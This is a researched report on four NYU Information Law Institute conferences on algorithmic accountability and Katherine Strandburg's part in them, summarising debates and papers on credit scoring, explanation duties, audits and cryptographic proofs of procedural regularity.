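# Katherine Strandburg and the NYU Information Law Institute's conferences on algorithmic accountability

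## The Information Law Institute and Strandburg's part in its conferences

The Information Law Institute is a research centre at New York University (NYU) School of Law that studies privacy, information technology and law. Between 2013 and 2018 it held four conferences on automated decisions, in which software decides or helps to decide something about a person, such as whether to grant them a loan. Lawyers, computer scientists, social scientists, regulators and people from industry discussed how those who build or use such software should answer for the results. Katherine Strandburg, a law professor at NYU, took part in all four conferences and appears to have become the institute's director between the second and the third.

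The Information Law Institute describes itself as an academic centre for the interaction of law and emerging information technologies, open to researchers from any discipline. Algorithms were only one of its subjects, and the thirteen events it lists from May 2013 to November 2018 include meetings on student privacy, open data and government access to data in the cloud. The four conferences in that list have no common title, so "series" is a convenient label and not the institute's own. It fits the first two best, since the institute presented the 2015 event as building on the 2013 conversation.

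### Automated decision tools and accountability

A loan officer deciding whether to lend to someone could just read the application, or she could consult a credit score, which software computes from records of how the applicant has borrowed and repaid. The scoring software is an automated decision tool because its output makes or informs a decision about a person. The applicant is the decision subject.

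Many of these tools are machine learning models, whose scoring rules are derived from data rather than written by hand. A developer collects the records of many past borrowers, each with input features (debts, missed payments, years of borrowing) and an outcome, such as whether the borrower defaulted. A program then searches for a mathematical mapping from features to outcome that fits these records well. The finished model predicts the outcome from a new applicant's features, and the lender uses the prediction to approve or reject the application or to set an interest rate.

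Strandburg (2019) explains in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that the outcome recorded in the data is often only a stand-in for what the decision maker wants to know. In her example, a judge considering release before trial wants to know whether the defendant will commit a serious crime, but the data may record arrests for any crime, which is a loose and biased substitute. The model may also be inscrutable, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output even when they are allowed to inspect it. Developers use such models anyway because a more complicated mapping can always fit the training data more closely.

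Involving a person in the decision only partly helps. Strandburg points out that consequential decisions are rarely fully automated, so someone usually has to combine the tool's output with other facts. A loan officer, for example, may know that an applicant missed payments during a hospital stay. If she does not know what went into the applicant's score, she cannot tell whether it already accounts for the hospital stay, or how far her decision should depart from the score.

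Algorithmic accountability refers to arrangements that make those who build or use automated decision tools answer for the results. Strandburg ties the need for it to delegation, because an agent may have different goals from the person who delegated the task, and that person often cannot check how the agent carried it out. A duty to explain is one of the basic remedies. In lending, an explanation that satisfies a rejected applicant may be of little use to a regulator, and vice versa. The applicant will want to know why the bank refused her and whether its records are right, while the regulator will care more about how the model treats applicants as a whole.

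Credit is a useful example because the stakes are easy to see, but Strandburg also lists sentencing, child welfare, employment and tax auditing among the decisions for which institutions use or are considering such tools.

### Strandburg's career and her roles

Strandburg came to law from physics. She took a doctorate at Cornell in 1984 and worked at Argonne National Laboratory, as a computational physicist in the Materials Science Division according to Lawfare's *Katherine J. Strandburg*. *Katherine J. Strandburg*, a profile from the Engelberg Center, NYU's centre for innovation law, describes her research subject as emergent and collective phenomena (patterns that arise from many interacting parts) and lists this work among the influences on her legal analysis. She took her law degree at Chicago in 1995. Her main legal fields are privacy, patents and innovation policy, which concerns how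 law encourages or hinders the making and sharing of new things.

Strandburg seems to have added algorithms to that list late. The Engelberg Center's annual report (2016) gave her fields as patent law, innovation policy and information privacy, and none of the four recent publications it listed has a title about automated decisions. The centre's later profile adds AI and predictive algorithms. This is weak evidence, since a centre for innovation law has its own reasons to put patents first, but it fits the order of her roles. She chaired other people's discussions in 2013 and 2015, spoke in 2017 and helped to organise a conference in 2018.

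| Date | Conference | Organisers | Strandburg's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 May 2013 | Governing Algorithms | Solon Barocas, Sophie Hood, Helen Nissenbaum, Malte Ziewitz | Moderator of the panel on finance |
| 28 February 2015 | Algorithms and Accountability | Joris van Hoboken, Helen Nissenbaum, Elana Zeide | Moderator of the panel on consumers and commerce |
| 27–28 April 2017 | Algorithms and Explanations | Information Law Institute; no individuals named in the programme | Speaker on the first panel; probably also an organiser, as the institute's director |
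| 16–17 November 2018 | Conference on Trade Secrets and Algorithmic Systems | Rochelle Dreyfuss, Katherine Strandburg, Julia Powles | Co-organiser |

Joris van Hoboken, Helen Nissenbaum and Elana Zeide organised the 2015 conference. The programme, the Information Law Institute's *Algorithms and Accountability Conference*, lists them as the committee and Strandburg only as a moderator. For the 2017 conference, the Institute's *Algorithms and Explanations* lists her on the opening panel but names no organiser, so her role in convening it is an inference from her post. Her role in the last conference in the table is clearer, because NYU Law's *Conference on Trade Secrets and Algorithmic Systems* lists her as an organiser.

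Which post Strandburg held in 2017 depends on when she succeeded Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who works on privacy and on the values that designers build into technology, as director. Nissenbaum was director at the time of the first conference, as NYU Law reported in June 2013. An undated biography from SASE, a learned society for socio-economics, still gives her that title and lists a book of hers from 2015. The only date for the change comes from Justia's *Katherine Jo Strandburg*, a profile in an online directory of lawyers, which lists Strandburg as faculty director from July 2016. The Information Law Institute's *People* confirms the succession, listing Strandburg as faculty director and Nissenbaum as former director, but gives no dates. No NYU page found for this report dates the change. If Justia is right, Nissenbaum was probably director for the first two conferences and Strandburg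 for the last two.

### Governing Algorithms, May 2013

The first conference was the broadest. The institute hosted it with NYU's Department of Media, Culture, and Communication, with support from an Intel research centre for social computing. Ziewitz, then a postdoctoral fellow at NYU, posted the announcement, *Governing Algorithms* (2013), to a mailing list. In it he described the subject as the growing interest in algorithms outside computer science. Accountability was one of several themes, alongside secrecy, inscrutability, regulation and resistance.

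The conference title has two readings. Algorithms govern people by sorting and ranking them, and people may want to govern algorithms. In *Governance by algorithms* (2013), Musiani, who attended the conference, took the ambiguity to be deliberate.

About seven weeks before the event, three of the four organisers wrote a twelve-page "provocation piece", *Governing Algorithms* (Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz, 2013), for the speakers to answer. They began with grand claims then in circulation, such as the claim that algorithms had written symphonies as moving as Beethoven's, and asked what algorithms actually do and whether "the algorithm" is a coherent thing to study. They also asked, as Musiani reports, whether designing an algorithm asserts authority over more than the algorithm itself, whether legal reasoning about these systems should shift to the writing of code, what regulation would look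 like and whether it would be possible, and what it would mean to resist an algorithm.

This matters for accountability because someone who blames "the algorithm" for a refused loan might mean the code, the data behind it, the firm that tuned it or the bank that chose the cut-off, and a different party ought to answer for each.

The conference opened on Thursday with talks by the computer scientist Robert Tarjan and by Claudia Perlich, chief data scientist at the advertising company m6d. Friday had four panels. In each, a main speaker presented a paper written in response to the provocation piece, and two other scholars replied to the paper.

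Strandburg moderated the panel on finance. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, presented "The Emperor's New Codes", which covered consumer credit scoring, financial modelling and high-frequency trading. According to NYU Law, he challenged the advocates of algorithmic finance to justify the way it works. Moritz Hardt, then a researcher at IBM and one of the two respondents, wrote up the exchange in *Occupy algorithms* (Hardt, 2013). In his summary, which he calls an oversimplification, Pasquale argued that the industry had abused algorithms to justify arbitrary and often unfair practices and to evade regulation. Pasquale attributed the failings of credit scores largely to a lack of transparency.

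The industry replies that people will manipulate a score if lenders reveal how it works, and Hardt thought this not unreasonable. The argument reflects Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Hardt noted that the law does not hold for everything a model might classify. A model that sorts types of rock can be public because rocks do not react to it, as people do within the limits of the time and money they are willing to spend. He had once read that the number of books in the parental home is a good predictor of success at high school. If an entrance test used that number, parents would buy books. A system that only keeps people honest would not stop this, since the parents really would own the books. Hardt wondered whether one could design learning algorithms that are provably robust to manipulation, and guessed that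 there was an interesting notion to be found.

How much the risk of gaming weakens Pasquale's argument depends on the signal and on who sees the model. Buying books does not make a child a better pupil, so disclosure ruins that measure. But an applicant who starts paying her bills on time to raise her score has become, at least in part, the borrower the lender was looking for. A lender could also show its model to a regulator in confidence without teaching applicants how to game it, so gaming is a much weaker reason against inspection than against publishing everything.

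Hardt's task on the panel was to say what computer science could offer, and NYU Law says he spoke about how computer scientists might account for fairness when designing algorithms. He found the task hard because he knew of little work to draw on. One paper he mentioned, by Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge, is about the computational difficulty of pricing financial derivatives, a quite different problem from the refused loan.

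Tal Zarsky, a law professor at the University of Haifa, criticised Pasquale's paper using law and economic analysis. Hardt called his counter-arguments excellent but did not list them. Zarsky's subsequent article, *The Trouble with Algorithmic Decisions* (2016), is a fuller record and separates complaints about efficiency from complaints about fairness, and automation from opacity. These distinctions matter for credit because a score can predict default well and still be unfair, and publishing a score would not by itself make it accurate or fair. In *Governing Algorithms*, an introduction to the same journal issue, Ziewitz (2016) describes Zarsky as sceptical of the widespread claim that credit ranking algorithms are flawed and discriminatory. His disagreement with Pasquale therefore went beyond secrecy to whether the criticism of the scores was sound.

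Speakers on the other panels took a broader view of who should be accountable. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie spoke on the algorithms that decide what counts as relevant, in search results for instance. Hardt took from that session that an apparently neutral ranking contains hundreds of design choices the user never sees. Lucas Introna, of Lancaster University, distinguished an algorithm's code from what the algorithm does in use. Daniel Neyland, a sociologist, had served as in-house ethicist on a project to build a video surveillance system and had found it hard to give the engineers advice they could act on. Hardt wrote that he had no idea how to approach the question of who is accountable for what such a system does.

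Two days of discussion did not settle the organisers' opening question. Ziewitz recalls that near the end, a young man asked what an algorithm actually is. Five of the speakers, including Zarsky and Neyland, developed their contributions into articles for a 2016 issue of the journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. In his introduction to the issue, Ziewitz answered the young man's question by saying that an algorithm is many diverse things, so there may be no single "they" to govern.

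## What was debated in 2015 and 2017

By 2015 the institute had narrowed its subject from algorithms in general to algorithms in media, commerce and education. *Save the Date*, the advance notice Gurses circulated, described the concern as whether existing ways of governing algorithmic decisions were adequate for new problems of transparency, fairness and equal treatment. In 2017 the institute narrowed the subject again, to a single remedy, explanation.

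### Algorithms and Accountability, February 2015

The 2015 conference took up one Saturday. Nissenbaum opened it, and six speakers then shared a ninety-minute session called "Firestarters". Pasquale and Barocas, both familiar from 2013, were among them. Each of the three settings had an hour and three speakers:

- **Media:** Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan, Joris van Hoboken of NYU and James Grimmelmann of the University of Maryland.
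- **Commerce:** Julie Brill of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that protects consumers, with Oren Bar-Gill of Harvard and Natasha Schüll of MIT.
- **Education:** Michael Hawes of the US Department of Education, Mitchell Stevens of Stanford and danah boyd of the research institute Data & Society.

Karen Yeung of King's College London, Ed Felten of Princeton and Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University made up the closing panel. As late as January, the Information Law Institute circulated a programme that listed Susan Silbey on this panel and George Siemens on the education panel, where boyd later appeared. Neither Silbey nor Siemens is in the final version.

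The three settings differ in what a person could complain about. When a bank refuses someone a loan, it has made a decision, and that person can ask for the reasons. A reader whose news feed leaves out a story probably doesn't know the story exists and hasn't been refused anything. Education has some of both, since a college can reject an applicant and software can steer a student towards easier courses through many small recommendations.

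The final programme has no summaries of the talks. NYU Law's *Information Law Institute co-hosts conference on the legal, policy, and ethical challenges* (2015) adds only a selection of attendees' tweets. Brill, however, published the text of her speech, so her full argument is on record.

### Julie Brill on credit scores and car sensors

Strandburg, as moderator, asked the commerce panel to discuss the rise of algorithmic decisions in consumer commerce. Brill gave the overview and left the detailed examples to Bar-Gill and Schüll. In *Scalable Approaches to Transparency and Accountability in Decisionmaking Algorithms*, Brill (2015) argued that the data going into an algorithm and the results coming out can matter more to consumers than the algorithm itself, and that consumers should therefore have more control over both.

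She began by separating two kinds of decision, because US law treats them very differently. Marketing decisions determine which advertisements a person sees. Companies collect data on what people do, build profiles from it and sort people into segments by observed or inferred traits. This can harm people even though nobody is refused anything. In Brill's example, a consumer who sees advertisements for high-interest payday loans, and none for a bank's cheaper entry-level products, may end up with a more expensive loan than her finances warrant. Federal law prohibits unfair or deceptive marketing, but Brill said it generally does not cover the data companies use to target advertisements or the resulting targeting.

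Eligibility decisions determine whether someone gets credit, insurance, a job or housing, and at what cost. The US has had a strong law on these decisions since 1970, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and Brill described what led to it. Borrowers had once depended on knowing the local banker or having a good name in town. Credit bureaus, which compile records on borrowers and sell them to lenders, replaced much of this, and in the 1950s and 1960s people grew uneasy about how much information the bureaus held and whether it was accurate. The act gives consumers rights to see, dispute and correct the information in their credit reports. It also limits the purposes for which bureaus may sell reports, and requires anyone who turns a consumer down because of a report to notify that consumer.

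The act applies only to reports from third parties. Brill described a car insurer that had used credit scores to help set premiums. It could instead ask customers to install a sensor that monitors how they drive, and charge more to those who refuse. Because the insurer would be collecting the data itself, the act's rules on access and accuracy would not apply. A driver could use the act to dispute a missed payment on her credit report but not a record of harsh braking, although either could raise her premium. Brill expected such cases to become more common. She put the number of connected devices at about 25 billion and cited an estimate of 50 billion within five years.

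This seems the most telling example in the speech because it shows that the act's limits are odd. The driver cares about her premium, but the act's protections depend on who gathered the information used to set it. Other laws, such as state insurance regulations, may still protect her even though this act does not.

Brill took a second example from the FTC's May 2014 report on data brokers. Brokers sell "risk mitigation" services, which businesses use to verify customers' identities or detect fraudulent purchases. The act covers some uses of these services, but important ones fall outside it. In those cases, a false alarm could prevent an honest customer from buying something, and she would have no right under the act to correct the mistake.

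She then asked whether the FTC could investigate such scores itself. It had done so once, after insurers began using credit scores to set car premiums and people asked what went into the scores and whether they hurt some groups more than others. Congress ordered the study in 2003, and it took nearly four years. By Brill's account, it found that the scores were not a proxy for characteristics such as race or sex, meaning roughly that they did not predict insurance claims just by standing in for those characteristics. This finding does not rule out unequal effects, because a score can predict claims well within every group and still be lower on average for one of them, whose members would then pay more.

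Brill valued the study for informing companies, consumers and policymakers alike, but she did not think it could serve as a model. Neither the FTC nor any other federal agency had the capacity to examine every score in use. In a phrase she borrowed from technologists, the approach "doesn't scale". Her alternative was to divide the work:

- **Consumers** would control more of the information that feeds the algorithms. They could tell data brokers not to use their data for marketing, and could correct data used for risk mitigation and comparably serious decisions.
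- **Companies** would provide usable tools for this, such as a central website, and would check whether their own analytics had unfair, unethical or discriminatory effects.
- **Technologists** would help to build the tools and would use their expertise to judge whether a practice risked excluding groups defined by sensitive traits.

Brill credited Barocas with pointing out that consumers cannot see some of the pipelines that carry data to algorithms. Her remark is one of the few records of what the Firestarters speakers said. These hidden pipelines also complicate the first item on Brill's list, since people are unlikely to correct a file they have never heard of. Her central website was meant to help with this.

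Much of Brill's plan was voluntary. She wanted legislation on transparency and consumer control, and urged industry to do more without waiting for it, but she proposed no new legal duty for companies to check their own analytics. She warned that a firm sorting "good" customers from "troublesome" ones might end up tracking them along racial lines, and mentioned a *Harvard Business Review* article that described this kind of result as inevitable. Yet under her proposal the firm would decide whether and how to look for the problem, and whether to tell anyone what it found. The FTC would bring enforcement actions in appropriate cases and encourage best practices.

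Brill's point about scale shows that the FTC could not do every study itself, so it makes sense that a regulator short of staff would want companies to do the testing. But it doesn't show that companies should be free to skip the tests. A company that finds discrimination in its own scores has an obvious reason to keep quiet, and the FTC can only act on what it learns about. A law could have required firms to test their scores and report the results, with the FTC checking a sample.

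Control over data also has limits. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because its model gives great weight to one missed payment. She can have the record corrected and apply again if it is wrong, but if it is accurate, her complaint is about the weight, which is part of the algorithm. Testing outcomes might show that the model treats a whole group badly, but it would not tell this applicant why she was refused.

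### Christian Sandvig's research agenda

In the media session, Sandvig treated accountability as a matter for researchers. *A Research Agenda for Accountable Algorithms* (Sandvig, 2015) includes a video of his eleven-minute talk. He said the talk was partly a response to work on ethics by machine learning researchers, which he admired, and that he wanted to consider what else might be needed. A copy on his own blog, *Accountable Algorithms* (2015), links that work to an essay by Hanna Wallach on big data, machine learning and the social sciences. The agenda was unfinished, and he asked readers to suggest replacements for the question marks on his slides.

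A reader asked whether the framework would also apply to paid placement, such as advertisements in Facebook's news feed, and Sandvig thought it would. He cited research by Latanya Sweeney, who had found that searches for names given mostly to Black people were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. People had first noticed the problem by looking at the advertisements beside their own search results. Sandvig labelled the case "discoverable, predictable", apparently two of the categories in his framework, though he doesn't define them in his reply. He added that many people also believed that click fraud was rampant and that advertisers were not getting the audience they paid for.

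The post also advertises a workshop at Oxford called "Auditing Algorithms". An algorithm audit tests a system from outside by comparing its outputs for chosen inputs or users. To audit search advertising, a researcher could enter many names, record the advertisements shown for each and compare the results between groups. It is unclear from the post how much of the talk concerned audits. The method is relevant to the weak point in Brill's plan because an outside researcher does not depend on the company's willingness to examine itself.

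Audits suit some of Brill's cases much better than others. Anyone can type a name into a search engine, but inventing thousands of borrowers with convincing credit histories, or drivers with a year of sensor data, would be far harder. The decisions with the highest stakes may therefore be among the hardest to test from outside.

### Algorithms and Explanations, April 2017

In their abstract, the organisers of the 2017 conference set out the familiar argument that powerful people will make fewer errors, abuse their power less and act less arbitrarily if they have to explain their decisions. Machine learning complicates this argument because it promises more accurate decisions but leaves the rationale for each one opaque. The organisers therefore asked when, and to what extent, law or ethics should require a decision-maker to give a "humanly meaningful" explanation of an individual decision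 to the people affected or to society at large.

The wording rules out some easy answers. A bank could give a rejected applicant every number in its scoring model, but she still wouldn't understand why she was refused. It could also describe how the model treats applicants in general, but that wouldn't explain her own refusal. The audience matters too, because an explanation for the applicant can refer to her debts and missed payments, which the bank could hardly publish.

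Greater accuracy would weaken only part of the case for explanation. If a model makes fewer mistakes than loan officers do, there is less need for explanations that help to catch mistakes, although someone still has to show that the model is better. Accuracy would not reduce the need for explanations that help to catch abuse, because a lender could use a very accurate model and still set its cut-off to keep out people from a certain neighbourhood.

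Nine panels discussed the question over two days. The first four were general and the other five each took one field.

| Panel | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Reasons for reasons from law and ethics | Kevin Stack (Vanderbilt), Katherine Strandburg (NYU), Andrew Selbst (Yale and Georgetown) |
| Automated decision-making and challenges to explanation-giving | Duncan Watts and Solon Barocas (Microsoft Research), Jenna Burrell (Berkeley) |
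| Modes of explanation in machine learning | Foster Provost and Enrico Bertini (NYU), Krishna Gummadi (Max Planck Institute for Software Systems), Anupam Datta and Alexandra Chouldechova (Carnegie Mellon), Zachary Lipton (UC San Diego) |
| Regulatory approaches | Sandra Wachter (Oxford), Deven Desai (Georgia Tech), Alison Howard (Microsoft) |
| Health | Francesca Rossi (IBM), Rich Caruana (Cornell), Federico Cabitza (Milano-Bicocca) |
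| Consumer credit | Dan Raviv (Lendbuzz), Aaron Rieke (Upturn), Frank Pasquale (Maryland) |
| Media | Gilad Lotan (BuzzFeed), Nicholas Diakopoulos (Maryland), Brad Greenberg (Yale) |
| The courts | Julius Adebayo (Fast Forward Labs), Paul Rifelj (Wisconsin public defenders), Andrea Roth (Berkeley) |
| Policing and surveillance | Jeremy Heffner (HunchLab), Dean Esserman (Police Foundation), Kiel Brennan-Marquez (NYU) |

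The Information Law Institute's programme lists video for eight of the panels and for an evening discussion led by Jer Thorp of the Office for Creative Research. It lists none for the panel on policing and surveillance, and the programme entry seems to be all that survives of that panel. The programme gives each panel's title and participants' names but no summary, so it shows what the organisers wanted discussed but not what the speakers argued.

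The first general panel, Strandburg's, dealt with why anyone should have to give reasons, and the second with why giving them is hard when software is involved. The third dealt with what kinds of explanation machine learning allows and the trade-offs involved. It was by far the longest; it had six speakers and ran for two and three-quarter hours, including a break.

A lender that has to explain its decisions faces trade-offs. It could use a simple model that adds or subtracts points for each missed payment and each year of borrowing. Anyone could follow it, but it might predict defaults less well than a more complicated model. Or the lender could use the complicated model and run a second program that alters the applicant's details one at a time until the decision changes. That might produce a useful explanation, such as that the applicant would have got the loan with two fewer missed payments.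 But this describes only how the model behaves for very similar applicants, and altering other details might have produced a different reason. A legal duty to explain would have to specify which of these counts as an explanation.

That was a natural subject for the fourth panel, on regulation. Its speakers were two academics and Howard, with no regulator on the panel. Howard was from Microsoft, which had paid for part of the conference.

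The five panels on particular fields show how much depends on who receives the explanation. In health, the first person to need one is often the doctor, who must decide whether to act on a model's output before the patient hears about it. All three speakers on that panel came from computing. The credit panel had a wider range of interests, with Raviv from a lending company, Rieke from the technology policy group Upturn, and Pasquale, who had criticised secret credit scores at the 2013 conference.

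Rifelj, on the courts panel, was the only speaker at the conference whose job was to represent decision subjects. A defence lawyer needs an explanation she can challenge in front of a judge, which is a more demanding standard than an explanation her client can understand. The panel had no judge or prosecutor to describe what a court needs from a risk score.

Policing fits the organisers' question least well. Heffner worked at the software firm Azavea on HunchLab, which forecast where crime was likely. Police departments use such forecasts to decide where to send patrols. When a street gets more patrols, no one has made an individual decision about the people who live there. Any explanation owed is probably owed to the neighbourhood or the city, and it would have to cover the whole pattern of patrols.

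### What changed between the two conferences

The 2015 conference had 18 panel speakers and just under six hours of panels, while the 2017 conference had 30 speakers and a little over twelve hours. Only Barocas and Pasquale spoke on panels at both. Both conferences covered media. In 2017 the topic of commerce narrowed to consumer credit, and health, courts and policing replaced education.

The mix of speakers changed more than the topics did. None of the 2015 speakers represented a company, but eight of the 30 in 2017 had corporate affiliations, including three from Microsoft. Some of the eight were researchers, but Raviv and Heffner came from firms whose products were the kind under discussion. Only a few speakers in 2015, such as Felten, came from computing, but in 2017 people from the field made up a long technical panel and the whole session on health. This suited the new question, since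 whether a lender can explain its model's decisions is partly a technical matter. Two federal officials spoke in 2015 and none in 2017, so a conference on legal duties to explain had nobody from an agency like Brill's to say what it could enforce.

The 2015 conference asked whether existing safeguards were enough, a question broad enough to include both Brill's proposals on data and Sandvig's research agenda. In 2017 the organisers looked closely at one safeguard, which concerned how an algorithm gets from its inputs to its outputs. Brill had thought this less important to consumers than control over the inputs and outputs themselves. But an applicant who has an accurate credit file and a refusal letter may still want to know how the lender reached its decision.

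## The papers linked to the conferences and what they argue

Four papers published between 2017 and 2019 have a documented link to the conferences. In the law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and six co-authors thank participants at an NYU law conference they call "Accountability and Algorithms", presumably the 2015 conference with its title reversed. Two of the co-authors, Barocas and Felten, had spoken there. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas thank Strandburg and the participants at the 2017 conference, where both men spoke. The third and fourth papers appeared in 2019. Strandburg wrote the third alone and the fourth with Ignacio Cofone, who had been a research fellow at the institute.

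The evidence that a conference led to a paper is strongest for Strandburg's paper with Cofone, though even there it isn't proof. In NYU Law's 2020 article *Inner Workings*, Strandburg recalls that she became familiar at the 2017 conference with how trade secrecy claims hide the workings of algorithms from the people they affect. The evidence is weaker for the other papers, because Selbst and Barocas thank participants at eight events, and Strandburg might have written about explanation without speaking on a panel about it.

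### Showing that everyone got the same rule

Kroll and colleagues argue that the source code of a bank's scoring software would often not show a rejected borrower whether the bank had decided on a whim. Most people cannot read code, and even experts miss flaws in it. The Heartbleed flaw, which put most internet users at risk, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could inspect. Machine learning code reveals even less, because it contains the method for deriving a rule from data but not the rule itself. Even if the bank published a rule the borrower could understand, she would have to take its word that it had used that rule in her case.

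Testing the software from outside has limits too, since a tester can try only some of the possible inputs. Rice's theorem, a result in theoretical computer science, shows that no program can reliably check every other program for a given kind of behaviour. Kroll and colleagues therefore want designers to build in the evidence from the start.

Their first goal is procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker fixes a rule in advance and applies it consistently. Two cryptographic tools can demonstrate this while keeping the rule secret. To make a cryptographic commitment, the bank computes a short string from a file and publishes it. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the bank cannot later pass off a different file as the original. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a seller could prove that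 she had paid enough tax without disclosing her sales.

A bank could combine the two as follows:

1. Before any applications arrive, it publishes a commitment to its scoring rule, *f*.
2. For each applicant, it publishes one commitment to her data, *x*, and another to its decision, *y*.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*, so anyone can check that the hidden rule, applied to the hidden data, gives the hidden decision.
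4. Applicants confirm that the commitment to *f* is the same for all of them.
5. If someone sues, a court can order the bank to reveal the rule and the data, and can check both against the published commitments.

This is why the co-authors call disclosing source code both unnecessary and insufficient. Such a proof can even show that an applicant's score would have been the same if her recorded gender had been different.

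Decisions that involve chance need an extra step. The US State Department's Diversity Visa Lottery, for example, allocates a limited number of visas at random. A corrupt operator could rerun such a draw until a favoured applicant won, and every run would look equally valid. In one case of tampering, a court convicted an employee of an American lottery association who had installed software on the machine that controlled its draw. The extra step is to compute the whole draw from a single starting number that no interested party can choose or predict.

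Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good. A bank could commit to a rule that penalises applicants from one neighbourhood and then prove that it had applied the rule faithfully. The proof also does not test whether the data is accurate, so it would not catch a false record of a missed payment. The scheme deals well with favouritism, but it does not address a borrower's objection to the rule itself.

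### Rules that defy intuition

Selbst and Barocas argue that secrecy and the need for expertise are old problems, and that machine learning stands out because its models can be inscrutable, nonintuitive or both. An inscrutable model is hard to follow even on inspection, and how hard depends partly on four mathematical properties. A model is easier to follow if, as an input increases, its output changes at a steady rate (linearity), always moves in the same direction (monotonicity) and never jumps (continuity), and if it depends on few variables (low dimensionality).

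A model is nonintuitive when people can state its rule but cannot say why the rule should work. For example, one study found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The rule is simple, but it is hard to say whether an employer should use it.

Most legal and technical work on explanation deals only with inscrutability. Once people can read a model, they judge it by intuition, which works when the mistake is glaring. For example, researchers found that a program trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background of the photographs, which is obviously not a property of wolves. But people are also good at inventing stories to fit whatever they are told. While writing, Selbst and Barocas remembered the snow finding but disagreed about which animal had been standing in it until they looked it up.

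They do not want the law to restrict models to intuitive features, because much of the value of machine learning comes from finding patterns that nobody would have guessed. They would have developers document how they built a model and how people use it. For a credit score, developers would record whether the lender wanted to minimise defaults or maximise profit, what data it chose not to pay for, and how it uses the score. One lender might automatically reject anyone with a predicted default risk above 50 per cent, while a credit union might send everyone between 40 and 60 per cent to a loan officer. Developers could publish the record or hand it over in litigation.

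Such a record could reveal that a lender uses an accurate model to pick out people it can overcharge, which nobody could learn from the model alone. It is less useful in the browser example, because evidence of careful work might persuade a court that the employer acted responsibly but would not show why the choice of browser predicts anything.

### Strandburg on who owes explanations to whom

Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* considers how large institutions divide decision-making, whereas scholars had mostly pictured one decision-maker who owes reasons to the person affected and perhaps to the public. Suppose a state wants a better way to decide which defendants to jail before trial. The legislature, which Strandburg calls an agenda setter, sets the goal, such as preventing serious crime without locking people up needlessly. An agency, the rulemaker, turns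 the goal into criteria, which might include a risk score. Judges, the adjudicators, apply the criteria to each defendant. The public is the ultimate agenda setter for government decisions.

Explanations have to pass between all of them:

| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Legislature, courts and public | To show that the agency pursued the right goal with care, and to let others spot cases it overlooked |
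| Data scientists and the agency's subject experts | Each other | To make design choices that need both kinds of knowledge |
| Agency | Judges | To say what the score covers and how to combine it with other evidence |
| Judges | Defendants and appeal courts | To justify the decision and allow a challenge |

An inscrutable tool interferes with every one of these, including the explanation that judges need. Many states set a blood alcohol limit above which a court must find a driver intoxicated, and a judge can apply it without knowing why the limit is where it is. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, by contrast, a judge must consider the suggested sentence but may depart from it, and she cannot sensibly do so unless she understands its basis. An agency that adopts an inscrutable score therefore has fewer workable ways to let judges use their own judgment alongside it.

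Defenders of such tools often reply that human minds are black boxes too. Strandburg agrees, but argues that the law makes officials give reasons precisely because nobody can see into their heads and because they are prone to bias and error. An agency also has no single mind to look into. Nobody expects the reasons to record exactly what officials thought, but writing them down exposes gaps in an argument, and officials who expect critics to read them have a motive to choose rules they can defend.

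This is persuasive, and it also prepares the ground for her own proposal. If reasons are useful without a view into the official's head, they may be useful without a full view into the model, as long as somebody made choices that need defending. Strandburg identifies four components of a decision system that developers can explain in ordinary language, however inscrutable the model. For the tool that advises judges on release, they might be:

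- the criterion that the tool assesses, such as the risk of a serious crime
- the outcome variable that stands in for it, such as an arrest for any crime
- the features that count as evidence, such as earlier convictions
- the combination scheme, such as a rule that judges start from the score and record their reasons for departing from it

US agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the main criticisms. Strandburg would have them publish all four components as part of the rule. A civil rights group could then object that the tool predicts arrests, and that police arrest some groups more readily than others. Agencies would put further information in the rulemaking record, the file of evidence that courts use to check whether an agency reasoned with care. This would include where the training data came from, whom they covered, how the developers tested the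 tool and the results. The data themselves would ordinarily stay confidential to protect privacy, and some technical details might also stay confidential.

Strandburg proposes a middle course between banning inscrutable tools and exempting them from explanation. No such tool can qualify as a published rule if readers must be able to work out how the rule would treat any imaginable case. She accepts a ban in some settings but fears that a general one would give up real benefits and would backfire, because officials who like the tools would look for narrower readings of the duty to explain. She thinks it even worse to pretend that the tools are not rules and so need no explanation, and suspects that this is closer to what agencies do.

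The plan needs people with the time and skill to read what agencies publish. Many agencies have no data scientist and buy their tools from vendors under confidentiality agreements. Strandburg tentatively suggests that smaller agencies could share experts, as could advocacy groups. Her framework also fits governments better than banks. She argues that the public has an interest in fair private decisions, but admits that the democratic case for giving reasons is weaker for those decisions.

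### Pneumonia patients with asthma

A medical example that Strandburg discusses challenges the proposal more than any of these practical problems. Rich Caruana, who spoke on the health panel in 2017, and his colleagues had worked on models to predict which pneumonia patients were in most danger, so that hospitals could decide how urgently to treat them. A neural network, which people find very hard to interpret, did very well in tests. The researchers also trained a simpler model on the same records. It was less accurate, but they could read its rules, and one rule rated patients with asthma as low risk.

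Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The asthma patients in the records had done well because hospitals routinely put them in intensive care. Selbst and Barocas add that people with asthma monitor their breathing, so they tend to arrive at the hospital earlier. The model reflected the good outcomes but not the reason for them. A hospital that relied on the model might have withheld the treatment that had kept these patients alive.

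Strandburg's disclosures would probably not have caught this in the neural network. Danger from pneumonia sounds like the right criterion, death is a reasonable outcome to predict, and asthma is an obvious feature to include. The record would have shown excellent test results, because the patients in the test data had received the same special care. Someone could have asked how treatment had affected the records, and Strandburg says the team could in principle have foreseen the problem, but they found it only by reading the simpler model. Even then, the neural network fitted the data more closely and might have learned other dangerous patterns missing from the simpler model.

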